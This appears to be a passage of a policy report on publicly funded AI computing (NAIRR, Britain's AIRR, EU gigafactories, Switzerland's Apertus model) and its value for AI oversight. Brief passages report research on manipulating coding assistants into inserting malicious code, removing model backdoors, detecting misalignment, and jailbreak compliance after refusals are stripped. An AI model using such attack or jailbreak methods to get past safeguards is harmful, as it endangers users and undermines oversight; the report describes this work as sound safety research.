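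Congress did not provide that money. At a 2024 hearing, a member of Congress asked how to judge whether $2.6 billion was the right amount, according to AIP, which covers science policy. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) noted that Congress had not fully authorised or funded NAIRR. The 2020 law provided for the task force but not the resource, so NSF presumably runs NAIRR under its general powers and from its general budget.

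NSF therefore began with a pilot that pooled existing resources. Thirteen other federal agencies contributed computers, data or expertise, and companies donated computing time and access to their models. The pilot was set to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, but full proposals were not due until February 2026. The pilot continued in the meantime.

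In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the operations centre with a partner in Texas (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The centre will run a single website for users, coordinate the organisations that supply computing power, and provide training and support. The $35 million is little more than 1 percent of the sum in the 2023 plan and does not pay for a new supercomputer, so the computing power still has to come from other budgets and from donors.

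NAIRR has survived the change of president, and NSF presents it as part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Most of the AI specialists hired under Biden did not stay in government. NAIRR's funding is less secure. NSF's research budget fell by $310 million, or 3 percent, in financial year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. If the budget keeps falling, NAIRR, which has no line of its own in the law, will have to compete with everything else NSF supports.

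### How researchers apply and what they receive

A researcher can apply at any time with a proposal of up to three pages. It has to explain the scientific goal, calculate how much computing power the work needs, and show that the team can use it. At least two reviewers assess each proposal. A committee then matches the successful projects to particular machines or cloud services, and may change the amount of computing power requested.

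According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), applicants hear within three months and usually get access one to three weeks later. They must use the allocation within 12 months and make their results openly available. Teams that want to try a machine first can apply for a start-up allocation of up to three months, and reviewers consider these applications within two weeks.

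Some allocations are large by university standards. Nvidia gave selected teams at least four of its DGX machines for a month or more, according to the company's account, republished by 小泵 (2026) in *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. A DGX machine normally contains eight GPUs, so each team had at least 32, eight times what a typical academic could use.

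NAIRR provides free computing time but does not pay for the research itself, and the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* page tells applicants that they should already have funding. This limits who can benefit, because a professor who cannot pay a doctoral student to use the computing time gains little from it. Grants are also getting harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's success rate for grant applications fell from 26 to 19 percent in fiscal year 2025.

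*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. The share approved, a little under 60 percent, is a poor measure of unmet demand because some requests may still have been under review and some teams may have received less than they asked for. By September 2026 NSF counted more than 800 research projects. The San Diego centre's figure of about 900 also includes educators.

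Most of the computing time may still go to universities that are already strong in research. On NSF's older shared computers, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71 percent of users and three-quarters of computing time from 2014 to 2023, according to Allen and Taufer.

### How much computing power there is

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's first machines had the computing power of about 5,000 H100 chips. Meta planned to buy more than 350,000 H100s that year. The pilot's total was also misleading, because 87.5 percent of it came from a single Energy Department supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. The department had already kept Summit running past its planned closure without extra funding. The other machines equalled only about 600 H100s, and NAIRR users had to share them with other scientists.

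NSF's supercomputing centres have since bought better chips. The list that Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026 includes five machines with a total of 1,360 H100s or similar chips, as well as many older ones. NAIRR users still share these machines. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has roughly 500 times the computing power of those 1,360 chips.

NAIRR therefore does almost nothing to close the resource gap with frontier developers, but a few dozen GPUs can be enough for useful research on how finished models behave.

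### What companies donate

At the end of March 2025, federal agencies were supporting 266 NAIRR projects and industry was supporting 172, with some projects included in both figures. Industry accounted for about 39 percent of the combined count, but this does not measure its share of computing hours. Antypas reports that the largest awards involved industry and the Energy Department.

The table shows some of the main pledges, based on NSF's published list and its announcement about Voltage Park, a cloud company.

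| Company | Pledge to the pilot | Purpose or status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million, including $24 million of cloud computing | Cloud service "on pause" in January 2026 |
| Microsoft | $20 million of cloud credits | Also gives access to OpenAI's models |
| Voltage Park | 1 million hours on H100 chips | Science, engineering, health, climate and other fields |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects | "On pause" in January 2026 |
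| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million of access to its models | Up to $1 million for research on safety, evaluations and social effects |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Climate research only |

Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged $50 million, more than NSF will spend on the operations centre over five years. The donations probably cost the companies less than their stated value, because a cloud company can give away capacity it would not have sold. Voltage Park's million hours of chip time equals only about 114 chips running for a year.

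### The risk of depending on donors

A programme meant to support independent research can become dependent on companies that its users might criticise. One danger is that these companies can stop donating. Three donated services, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, were on pause in January 2026. The Hubble researchers had trained their models on Nvidia's cloud. A doctoral student who needs several years of computing cannot rely on these donations.

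Donors can also decide what their gifts are for. Anthropic's offer covers climate research, so researchers cannot use it to investigate whether Claude is safe. OpenAI's offer is much more useful for oversight, but it is worth $1 million, an amount the company took in every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The committee that matches projects to resources includes a representative of every organisation that supplies those resources. A team that wants to use a company's resources to look for flaws in that company's model may therefore have to reveal its plan to the company before it starts. Applicants who ask only for government resources can keep their proposals hidden from the companies. This protection is sensible, but it means giving up the donated computing time and free access to closed models.

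None of this shows that a donor has blocked a critical project. The concern is that, like the factory auditors in Gujarat, a researcher who needs more credits next year has an incentive not to embarrass the donor. Peer review and the duty to publish weaken that incentive but do not affect which questions researchers choose to ask.

NSF has a good defence of the arrangement because it delivered access quickly. The first round supported 35 projects, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*, and the total reached 350 within about 15 months of the launch. By contrast, in July 2024 NSF awarded about $457 million for its own large computing facility in Texas, which it planned to open in the financial year 2027. Waiting for that facility would have delayed researchers by about three years.

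Antypas also argues that the partnership offers a much richer range of resources than the government could provide alone. Researchers were using 80 percent of the partners' contributions by the end of the first year. No public supercomputer can provide access to a closed model such as Claude without the developer's agreement. Government machines can also be shut down, as Summit was.

The defence is convincing for a pilot but weaker for a permanent programme. NSF could keep using the same cloud services but pay for them. A contract would oblige the company to supply the computing time, and the company would not need a representative on the committee that discusses proposals. Replacing the Nvidia and Microsoft pledges would cost $50 million at the companies' own valuation. That is about 7 percent of the more than $700 million a year that NSF invests in AI, according to its *Super Intelligence*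 page. The government could also build more machines of its own, as Britain and the EU are doing.

### Which projects help with oversight

The pilot was initially meant particularly for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to CSET. By January 2026 its priorities were broader, with six focus areas. One combined interpretability (the study of how models work internally), security and trust with methods for scientific discovery. The others included faster science, simulations, sensitive data and training.

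The projects NSF publicises reflect this mixture. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one team training a model to identify crop pests and another using AI to plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. These projects could do a lot of good, but they won't help the government understand AI companies.

Several other projects are useful for oversight:

- Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while the output still looked normal. They found that this was a real risk, which matters to any department that buys such a tool.
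- The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, is a service for examining and altering what happens inside very large models. An ordinary customer sees only a model's answers.
- Hubble lets researchers study memorisation in models whose training they control, which helps with questions about privacy and copyright.
- A University of Washington team studied how to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

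*Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) lists the awards at the University of Utah. Two of the five full research projects examine the reliability of language models. One tries to detect misalignment, and the other tests compressed models, which are smaller and cheaper to run. The remaining three are about simulations, blood disorders and computing at remote sensors. One university's list is too short to show what share of the national programme is useful for oversight.

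Even the most relevant projects narrow the knowledge gap only indirectly. The Northeastern service needs access to a model's weights, so it cannot examine a closed model unless the developer cooperates. But the projects can produce tests that CAISSI could apply to unreleased models, and reveal types of failure that its staff should look for.

They also train people. A doctoral student who has spent three years studying the internals of large models could help ease the shortage of qualified auditors. NAIRR may contribute more to oversight by training such students than through any single paper, provided they do not all go to work for the developers.

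NSF could support more oversight without a bigger budget by reserving part of the resource's computing time for it. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended in 2024 that public computing programmes favour work that companies are likely to neglect, including scrutiny of large models and research on safety and security. They also recommended outside audits and controlled access to companies' models, because no one can examine a closed system with computing power alone.

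### The larger spending on AI for science

The federal government is spending far more on using AI in science than on giving independent researchers the means to study AI. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In July 2026 the Energy Department announced 278 awards under it, worth up to $5 billion in total, according to Skinner, who writes about research policy for SSTI. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes the $5 billion as coming from several agencies, including NSF and NASA, so it is unclear exactly whose budgets the money will come from.

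At the same event, NSF separately committed $400 million over four years to 20 laboratories that AI can operate remotely, and $83 million mainly to six data centres for research. It also offered $100 million for scientific datasets.

University researchers will receive a substantial part of this money. They lead 168 of the 278 Genesis projects, or 60 percent, while national laboratories lead 87 and companies lead 19. But the projects involve only 142 universities, fewer than the 157 companies. By comparison, NSF's general programme for sharing research computers has served more than 2,000 institutions.

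The application process also favours large universities. When the Energy Department opened a $293 million Genesis call in March 2026, applicants had about six weeks to meet the first deadline. Allen and Taufer point out that such calls suit institutions that already have research teams, partners and administrative staff.

The awards are also not designed for oversight. A chemist who wins one may get better AI tools and discover a useful material, but will learn little about whether a developer's safety claims are true. Bruch reports that the NAIRR operations centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission, which could push more of its computing time towards general science.

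Another concern is political control, because the administration has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal funding. Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress that too few grants were aimed at groundbreaking ideas and that NSF awards would remain merit-based. But researchers need funding before they can apply for NAIRR computing time. Under the proposed rule, a researcher investigating a company favoured by the White House might be denied that funding and so be unable to apply.

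The government could correct some of this imbalance cheaply. One percent of $5 billion is $50 million, as much as Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged to the pilot. NSF could use that to buy computing time for researchers who test AI models and study how they fail. Peer reviewers could choose the projects without showing the proposals to any company.

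## State-owned AI supercomputers in the UK and the EU

Britain and the European Union have bought their own AI supercomputers, so their researchers depend less on corporate donors than NAIRR's users do. Britain's largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has just under 1 percent of the computing power of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre. The British government plans to increase its public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030. The EU wants up to seven much larger sites, called gigafactories. However, companies would build and run them, and governments would be among their customers.

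### Britain's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, came fully into service in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with about the AI computing power of an H100, and draws about 5 megawatts. It cost about £225 million, nearly four times the AI Security Institute's basic annual budget. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is older and much smaller, with 1,024 Intel chips.

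Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 (roughly $55,000) per chip, compared with about $50,000 at New Carlisle. The British state therefore seems to have paid a fair price, and its machine is small mainly because the budget was small.

In August 2024, weeks after taking office, the Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. Of this, £500 million was to expand the AIRR and £800 million was for a general scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers argued that the Conservatives had never set the money aside. Isambard-AI survived because its funding was already committed.

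Within a year Labour had restored most of it. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits up to £750 million to the Edinburgh machine, due in 2027, and more than £1 billion to the AIRR. But the roadmap is a policy paper from Keir Starmer's government, which left office in July 2026, and a later government could drop it as easily as Labour dropped the Conservatives' plans. Machines the state already owns also need regular funding. When the roadmap was published, most of Britain's public research computers were due to reach the end of their working lives within 18 months.

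The UK's target for 2030 is 420 AI exaFLOPS, up from 21 in 2025. One exaFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) calculations per second. Isambard-AI provides nearly all of the 21, so the target is equivalent to about 20 Isambard-AIs, or 109,000 H100 chips. At Isambard-AI's price, the extra capacity would cost about £4.3 billion. The government has promised a little over £1 billion, so the plan works only if computing power falls to about a quarter of that price. This is possible because newer chips do more work per pound and most of the spending comes late in the period, but the plan leaves little room for chip prices to rise.

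The UK government also hasn't specified how precise the calculations must be. Chips do more calculations per second at lower precision, so a future minister could reach 420 exaFLOPS with fewer chips by counting less precise calculations.

The government plans to rent part of the new capacity from commercial cloud providers and combine it with its own machines. It is also looking for partnerships in which companies might design, build and operate new systems. Renting lets researchers start sooner, but the state does not keep the machines when the contract ends.

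### Who gets time on the British machines

Universities, public bodies and companies can apply for short projects under a general track. A second track gives longer access to research on the government's scientific priorities, such as nuclear fusion, new materials and medicine. A third track is for two government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies.

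The government's motto for allocating supercomputer time is "Inclusivity, but not equality". It prefers a few ambitious projects to many small ones, and it can redirect capacity in an emergency such as an epidemic. This approach favours experiments that a university group could never afford alone, but it also gives whoever sets the national priorities a lot of influence over what researchers study.

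The AI Security Institute has guaranteed computing time and decides for itself how to use it. According to the UK government, its uses include evaluating models, attacking their safeguards and analysing the risks of frontier AI. The roadmap does not give the size of the institute's share. A 5 percent share of Isambard-AI would equal 272 chips running all year, enough to repeat the Hubble research on memorisation about a dozen times.

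Unlike donors to NAIRR, AI companies cannot withdraw this computing time or restrict it to climate research. Ministers can still reduce it, and they have other interests to weigh. The institute's department also includes the Sovereign AI Unit, which has a budget of up to £500 million and has formed a partnership with Anthropic to gain what the government calls a "stake" in frontier AI. The department is therefore seeking the cooperation of a company whose models its own institute tests.

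### The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU buys supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, its partnership with European states and private members. EuroHPC now supports 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with technical help for researchers and companies. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that its JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. A second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027. However, the ranking is a poor guide to AI computing capacity because it measures scientific calculation and leaves out most private AI data centres.

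EU governments accept that these machines are too small for the most capable models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which created the legal basis for gigafactories, describes the best AI factories as suited to "mainly middle-range AI models". It estimates that the next generation of frontier models will need at least three to four times as many advanced chips.

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each gigafactory would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and about four times the power of the largest data centres now running in the EU. The Dutch industry organisation Holland High Tech gives more detailed minimums of 100,000 chips at each of three large sites and 75,000 at each of four medium ones, for a total of at least 600,000. New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, but chips installed in 2028 should each be worth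 several H100s. If each were worth three, the seven sites together would have slightly less computing power than the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

#### Who pays

The EU plans for about €30 billion of investment in AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). The law limits the EU's contribution to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Participating countries must at least match that contribution, and the companies must cover everything else, including running costs.

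The law let the EU either help pay for the equipment or promise to buy computing time of the same value, and the EU chose to buy time. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis by the European think tank Open Future, explains that investors must finance construction themselves but can count on the public purchases as revenue. This protects taxpayers if a site is never finished, since governments pay only for computing time that exists. But the public will not own the machines, and governments will be committed to buying time for at least five years while newer chips make the same work cheaper.

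Most of the EU's share is uncertain. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that a site can receive up to €500 million or €1 billion from the EU, depending on which of two schemes it applies under. If the four medium sites got the lower amount and the three large ones the higher, the total would be €5 billion. Open Future found that the EU has committed only €1 billion of this. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have yet to adopt.

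#### Who can use them

Governments receive computing time in proportion to what they contribute. If they contributed 34 percent at all seven sites, they could use at most about 200,000 chips. The real figure would probably be lower, because the price of computing time has to cover electricity, staff and profit as well as equipment.

The EU's share of this time is free for public bodies, for company research funded by certain EU programmes, and for innovation by small and fast-growing companies. The EU can also give free time to European projects that build open frontier models. It would choose these projects through a competition, and they would have to make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses.

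Each site will have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the countries that pay. The company needs this body's approval to change the site's ownership or strategic purpose, or to sign access agreements with foreign entities that could threaten the EU's interests. It must also report every year on how people used the EU's computing time.

The regulation reserves no computing time for the AI Office. EuroHPC's governing board can set special rules for security-related projects, so it could reserve time for the office without a new law. Britain guaranteed time to its testing body from the start, and doing the same would cost the EU very little.

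#### Delays

The EU planned up to five gigafactories, then raised the number to seven after strong interest from governments and industry, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. Eighteen countries have agreed to buy computing time jointly. The call for bids opened on 30 July 2026, and companies originally had until 12 November to apply.

On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the EU had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids may not mean much, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment. On 5 November the EuroHPC JU (2026) postponed the deadline for one of the two schemes to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. This delay was more worrying, because under the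 regulation governments should have made those commitments before the call opened. At the end of November the EU extended the other scheme's deadline to 30 December.

The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. A site would then have to start operating within 18 months of signing its contract, so the mid-2028 date given in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) leaves almost no time for further delay.

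### Why a twentyfold increase still means a smaller share

Britain's twentyfold expansion over five years is about 1.8-fold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 98-fold over five years at that rate. If both trends held, the share of the world's AI computing power in Britain's public machines would be about a fifth as large in 2030 as it was in 2025.

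This calculation assumes that Britain delivers its whole plan on time and measures computing power consistently. It also assumes that the total stock of chips grows at the same rate as chip sales. That is reasonable if sales keep growing at a steady rate and owners retire few chips, but growth has slowed since 2023 and could slow again. The table shows how much the result depends on the growth rate.

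| Yearly growth in world AI compute | Growth over five years | Britain's public share in 2030, relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 20-fold | Unchanged |
| 2-fold | 32-fold | 63 percent |
| 2.5-fold | 98-fold | 20 percent |
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 8 percent |

With 2.5-fold growth, Britain would need about 2,050 exaFLOPS by 2030 to keep its share. At the price the roadmap implies, that would cost about £5 billion instead of £1 billion. Britain would then have the equivalent of about 530,000 H100s, still less than New Carlisle has today.

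The EU faces a similar problem. According to Stan, the seven gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI computing power. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will grow more than sixfold between mid-2026 and mid-2028. The gigafactories alone would therefore not stop the EU's share from falling, though private data centres will also add to its total.

The UK government expects public machines to provide only a small part of the country's computing power. It is counting on private companies to build most of the 6 gigawatts of AI data centres that it thinks Britain will need by 2030. It wants at least one site of more than 1 gigawatt, which would draw over 200 times as much electricity as Isambard-AI.

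### What a public machine is large enough to do

Many valuable projects need a fixed amount of computing power, so a public machine can remain useful even as its share of world capacity shrinks. The table compares three training jobs. It assumes that all the chips work on one job without interruption, so the real times would be longer. The last job is hypothetical, and developers may not have used the whole of New Carlisle in this way.

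| Job | Chip hours | Time on all of Isambard-AI | Time on the AIRR at its 2030 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hubble models, for research on memorisation | 200,000 (older A100 chips) | Less than 2 days | About 2 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024 | 31 million (H100) | About 8 months | About 12 days |
| A 90-day run on all of New Carlisle | 1.5 billion (H100) | About 32 years | About 19 months |

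Safety research like the Hubble project can easily run on a public supercomputer. A team could also plant a flaw in one of several models and check whether a test detects it.

Testing needs even less computing power, since the British institute's full set of cyber tests costs only a few thousand dollars per model. The main benefit of a public machine is independence, because testers can run an open-weight model on it without the developer or a cloud company seeing their questions. The secure facility that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for testing closed models would need at most 512 chips, less than a tenth of the number in Isambard-AI. But a university machine with many users would need much stronger security before a developer could safely put a closed model on it.

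The computing needed for a fair test of hacking skill has been rising much faster than the AIRR is planned to grow. The institute might therefore need a larger share of the machine by 2030, even if it tested no more models than it does now.

Public supercomputers are also powerful enough to train specialised models. A model that predicts how drugs bind to proteins, or one that works well in a language companies neglect, can be useful without being the largest. The UK government is spending £8 million on OpenBind, a project to create open data on how drugs and proteins interact. Researchers could use the data to train drug-binding models on public machines.

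These budgets are too small to match frontier training. A run that takes New Carlisle one day would take Isambard-AI more than four months, and the largest private data centre, Colossus 2, is more powerful still. Even the 2030 AIRR would need well over a year to complete the 90-day run in the table, by which time developers would have moved on to newer models. Its computing power would also be split across several machines and cloud services, making it poorly suited to a single training run.

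A gigafactory with 100,000 of the latest chips could train a strong model, but probably only if its users agreed to give up most of the machine for months. Governments would control at most about a third of the capacity, and they plan to divide it among universities, small companies and public bodies. An EU government that wants a public frontier model would have to concentrate computing time on one project, which would disappoint almost everyone else who was promised some.

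### Dependence on American chips

A government that owns a data centre still depends on the companies that make its chips. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips and Dawn uses Intel's. For the gigafactories, the European Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so that bidders can get the hardware they need. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, which reproduces the Commission's announcement, describes the letters as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States.

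In November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the EU had tightened its chip requirements for AI gigafactories, which pushed bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive models. The EU has good reason to require powerful chips, since a site full of weak ones could not train advanced models. But fewer suppliers can meet stricter requirements, which weakens the buyers' position in price negotiations.

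Software makes it harder to switch away from Nvidia's chips. In *Computing Commons*, a 2025 study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Davies and Vipra note that Nvidia's chips require its own software, CUDA. A research group that has written its programs for CUDA would have to adapt them for other chips. Davies and Vipra therefore treat software as part of the computing system that a government buys.

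Britain and the EU both want to reduce this dependence. Britain promises to buy from a range of suppliers and to reserve part of the AIRR for new kinds of chip, which could give British start-ups a first customer and a place to show that their products work. The EU may set aside part of its hardware purchases for European start-ups. It can also negotiate joint contracts for scarce chips, and might get better terms than seven separate buyers could. These measures are unlikely to produce a European rival to Nvidia by 2028, so the first gigafactories will almost certainly run on American chips.

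### Should public money come with conditions?

Davies and Vipra think that public compute should change how AI develops, and that supplying more of it may not be enough to do this. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in Canada, the EU, India, Britain and the United States. Most of the programmes they studied mainly served researchers and did little to direct AI towards other public needs. They also found that two common aims conflict. A government that wants to win an international race will favour its strongest companies, while one that wants more varied public uses may prefer hospitals, local authorities and groups the market neglects.

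They warn that machines built for AI can strengthen existing monopolies unless governments also promote competition. Vouchers for commercial cloud computing carry a more direct risk because the money goes straight to the dominant companies. They recommend protecting public computing plans from industry lobbying, considering conditions on who uses the machines and how, and providing data and skills so that smaller organisations can benefit.

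The economists Mazzucato and Valletti argue that if governments spend heavily on AI without conditions, much of the money will enrich the companies whose power it was meant to reduce. Isambard-AI is a fair example, since a large part of its £225 million must have gone to Nvidia and to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built it. Britain got a useful machine, but the purchase did nothing to reduce Nvidia's market power.

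The gigafactories could even help the largest cloud companies directly. Open Future points out that bidders can rely on these companies as major early customers to show that a site will make money. The companies can keep control over the services they sell from the site, and those services may be exempt from some of the EU's sovereignty conditions. Public purchases would then make it easier to finance a data centre that Amazon, Google or Microsoft uses to expand in Europe.

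The EU has some protection against this. A bidder that depends on a few large customers must present a plan with deadlines for finding more European customers, and the regulation requires stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest when a chip or equipment supplier belongs to the consortium. European demand may be too low at first to pay for sites of this size, which would be a practical reason for the arrangement but also a reason to build fewer or smaller sites.

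A small buyer will struggle to enforce conditions on its suppliers. The AIRR's planned spending of about £300 million in 2029 would be a minor order for Nvidia, which could sell the same chips elsewhere. Britain has much more influence over the people who use its machines, because most of them could not otherwise afford the computing time. Yet none of the UK government's five principles for allocating time requires users to publish their results or share their models. NAIRR requires its users to make their results openly available, and Britain could do the same for academic projects, with exceptions for dangerous findings. Companies might accept a lighter requirement, such as sharing their safety tests.

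Governments could also require any company that trains a large model on a public machine to let a state testing body examine the model before release. This would give the British institute a right of access that it lacks today, without a new law. The requirement would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't need Isambard-AI. In the EU, it might apply to a large developer that rented part of a gigafactory, though bidders would probably object that it would drive away the customers they need.

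### The case for growth and security

Governments defend these projects mainly as a way to promote growth and security, which they may do even with a small share of the world's computing power. The UK government argues that researchers and start-ups without enough computing power give up ambitious projects or take them elsewhere. It reports that users routinely ask for more time than the existing public machines can provide. A start-up that trains its first model on the AIRR may later hire people, pay taxes and rent commercial computing power in Britain.

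This argument is plausible for small companies, which cannot pay for large machines in advance. But it is hard to tell how much growth the machines cause, because some users would have found computing power anyway. High demand for free computing time is also weak evidence of its value. Governments could learn more by comparing what projects that narrowly won computing time achieved over the next few years with what similar projects that narrowly missed it achieved.

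On security, EU commissioner Virkkunen calls the gigafactories' computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe". The British government more modestly wants enough capacity on British soil to protect sensitive data and give priority to urgent national work, whatever happens abroad. It expects to keep working with foreign suppliers and does not aim for self-sufficiency.

The modest version of the case for state ownership is convincing. A foreign company or government can cut off a cloud account overnight, but it would have much more trouble disabling a machine already in Bristol. Britain would still need foreign spare parts, software updates and eventually new chips, but it would have time, perhaps a few years, to find alternatives. That could matter a lot to a testing body or a health agency in a crisis.

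The EU's case is weaker while it invites foreign companies to help build and use its gigafactories. According to Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026), businesses from the United States, Britain, Japan and India can take part. The regulation allows the EU to exclude companies that threaten its security, and foreign investment may be the only way to raise €20 billion. But an American partner would remain subject to American law, and the US government could pressure it in a trade dispute. The EU could limit that risk by keeping its most sensitive work on machines EuroHPC owns and using the gigafactories for research and business that could survive an interruption.

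## Apertus: a language model built with public money

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Anyone can download the model and the code and data used to build it. Switzerland gave a significant share of its public computing power to this one project, whereas Britain and the EU divide their public supercomputers among many.

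### Who paid and what they built

Apertus is part of the Swiss AI Initiative, which the two universities launched in December 2023. CSCS contributed more than 10 million hours of GPU time on its Alps supercomputer to Apertus and related research, according to EPFL's *Apertus* page. The rest of the funding came from the ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities. The board is funding the initiative from 2025 to 2028, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*.

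Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it non-English, according to the project's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). Training the larger model used up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips, the type in Britain's Isambard-AI. The main run took about 6 million GPU hours, and the team estimates that the chips used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

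The team published the weights, saved versions from different stages of training, the training code, the scripts for rebuilding the data, and the tests. It also published a charter of 11 principles for the model's behaviour. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba usually release the weights of their open models but not the training data.

In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and sound and has an optional reasoning mode. The team continued training the original models instead of starting again. Apertus 2.0 is planned for 2027.

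### What building a model teaches

A testing body measures how a finished model behaves, while a team that builds one has to make the choices that produce that behaviour and learns the trade-offs of each.

Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists which pages automated programs may copy. In January 2025 the Swiss team checked these files for nearly two million of the largest sites and removed content from its training data if the owners had closed it to AI crawlers, even if the copy was made years before the owner objected. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages. The lost text may have been more valuable than average, because newspapers and other sites with careful writing are probably more likely to block crawlers. In nine languages, the team also discarded the 5 percent of documents that its software rated most toxic.

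To stop the model from reciting its training data, the team used a training method that skips about 2 percent of tokens, which makes it hard for the model to learn long passages word for word. To test this, the researchers planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the data, repeating some of them up to 128 times. On average, the models recited these passages no better than ones they had never been trained on. They still recited famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, because these appear on the web in many slightly different versions and the method skips different words in each. An outside tester could not run this experiment on a finished model without knowing which texts it was trained on and how often each appeared.

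Training also had technical problems that customers never see. Faults in the chips' driver software and in the operating system crashed machines or slowed them down. At this scale something failed every few hours, so the team saved its progress every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. The team also tried a less precise number format that made training 26 percent faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the model suddenly got worse, and they went back to the old format. If they had to repeat all of that training, the attempt lost about 90,000 GPU hours.

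The larger model improved less than expected in the last phase of training, and its lead over the small one was narrower than in most model families. The team suspects it set the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, too low. This may have been the most serious mistake, although it caused no crash. The team had no time to test other learning rates at full scale.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report that teaching the small model to hold conversations almost destroyed its ability to find information in very long documents. Its score on the longest version of one test fell from 55 to 8 percent, and further training brought it back to 45 percent. A testing body's result for one saved version of a model can therefore be badly wrong for the next. This is a problem for the British institute because developers choose which version it tests.

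### Which company claims a state could check

A government with access to a team like the one that built Apertus can judge some claims that it would otherwise have to accept. If a developer told a regulator that it was impractical to remove sites that had opted out from its training data, the Swiss researchers could explain how they did it and how much text they lost. If a developer claimed that its model did not reproduce books, the researchers would know to ask how often the model had seen each book in training. They could also compare a company's figures for electricity and computing time with their own.

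Safety claims about open-weight models are another example. Xu and colleagues removed the refusals from versions of their own models and tested whether these could help with weapons or other serious crimes, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals. With its safeguards on, the small model complied with 1.3 percent of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5 percent of those that used human-written jailbreaks. The team concludes that the main protection against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability. Officials should therefore be sceptical when the developer of a much more capable open-weight model relies on refusals to prevent misuse.

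This experience cannot replace access to the companies' unreleased models. Also, the university researchers who have it may leave. Of the 17 people in the core team for the first technical report, only eight are authors of the second. A regulator benefits from what the researchers learned only if it hires or consults them.

### How good the model is

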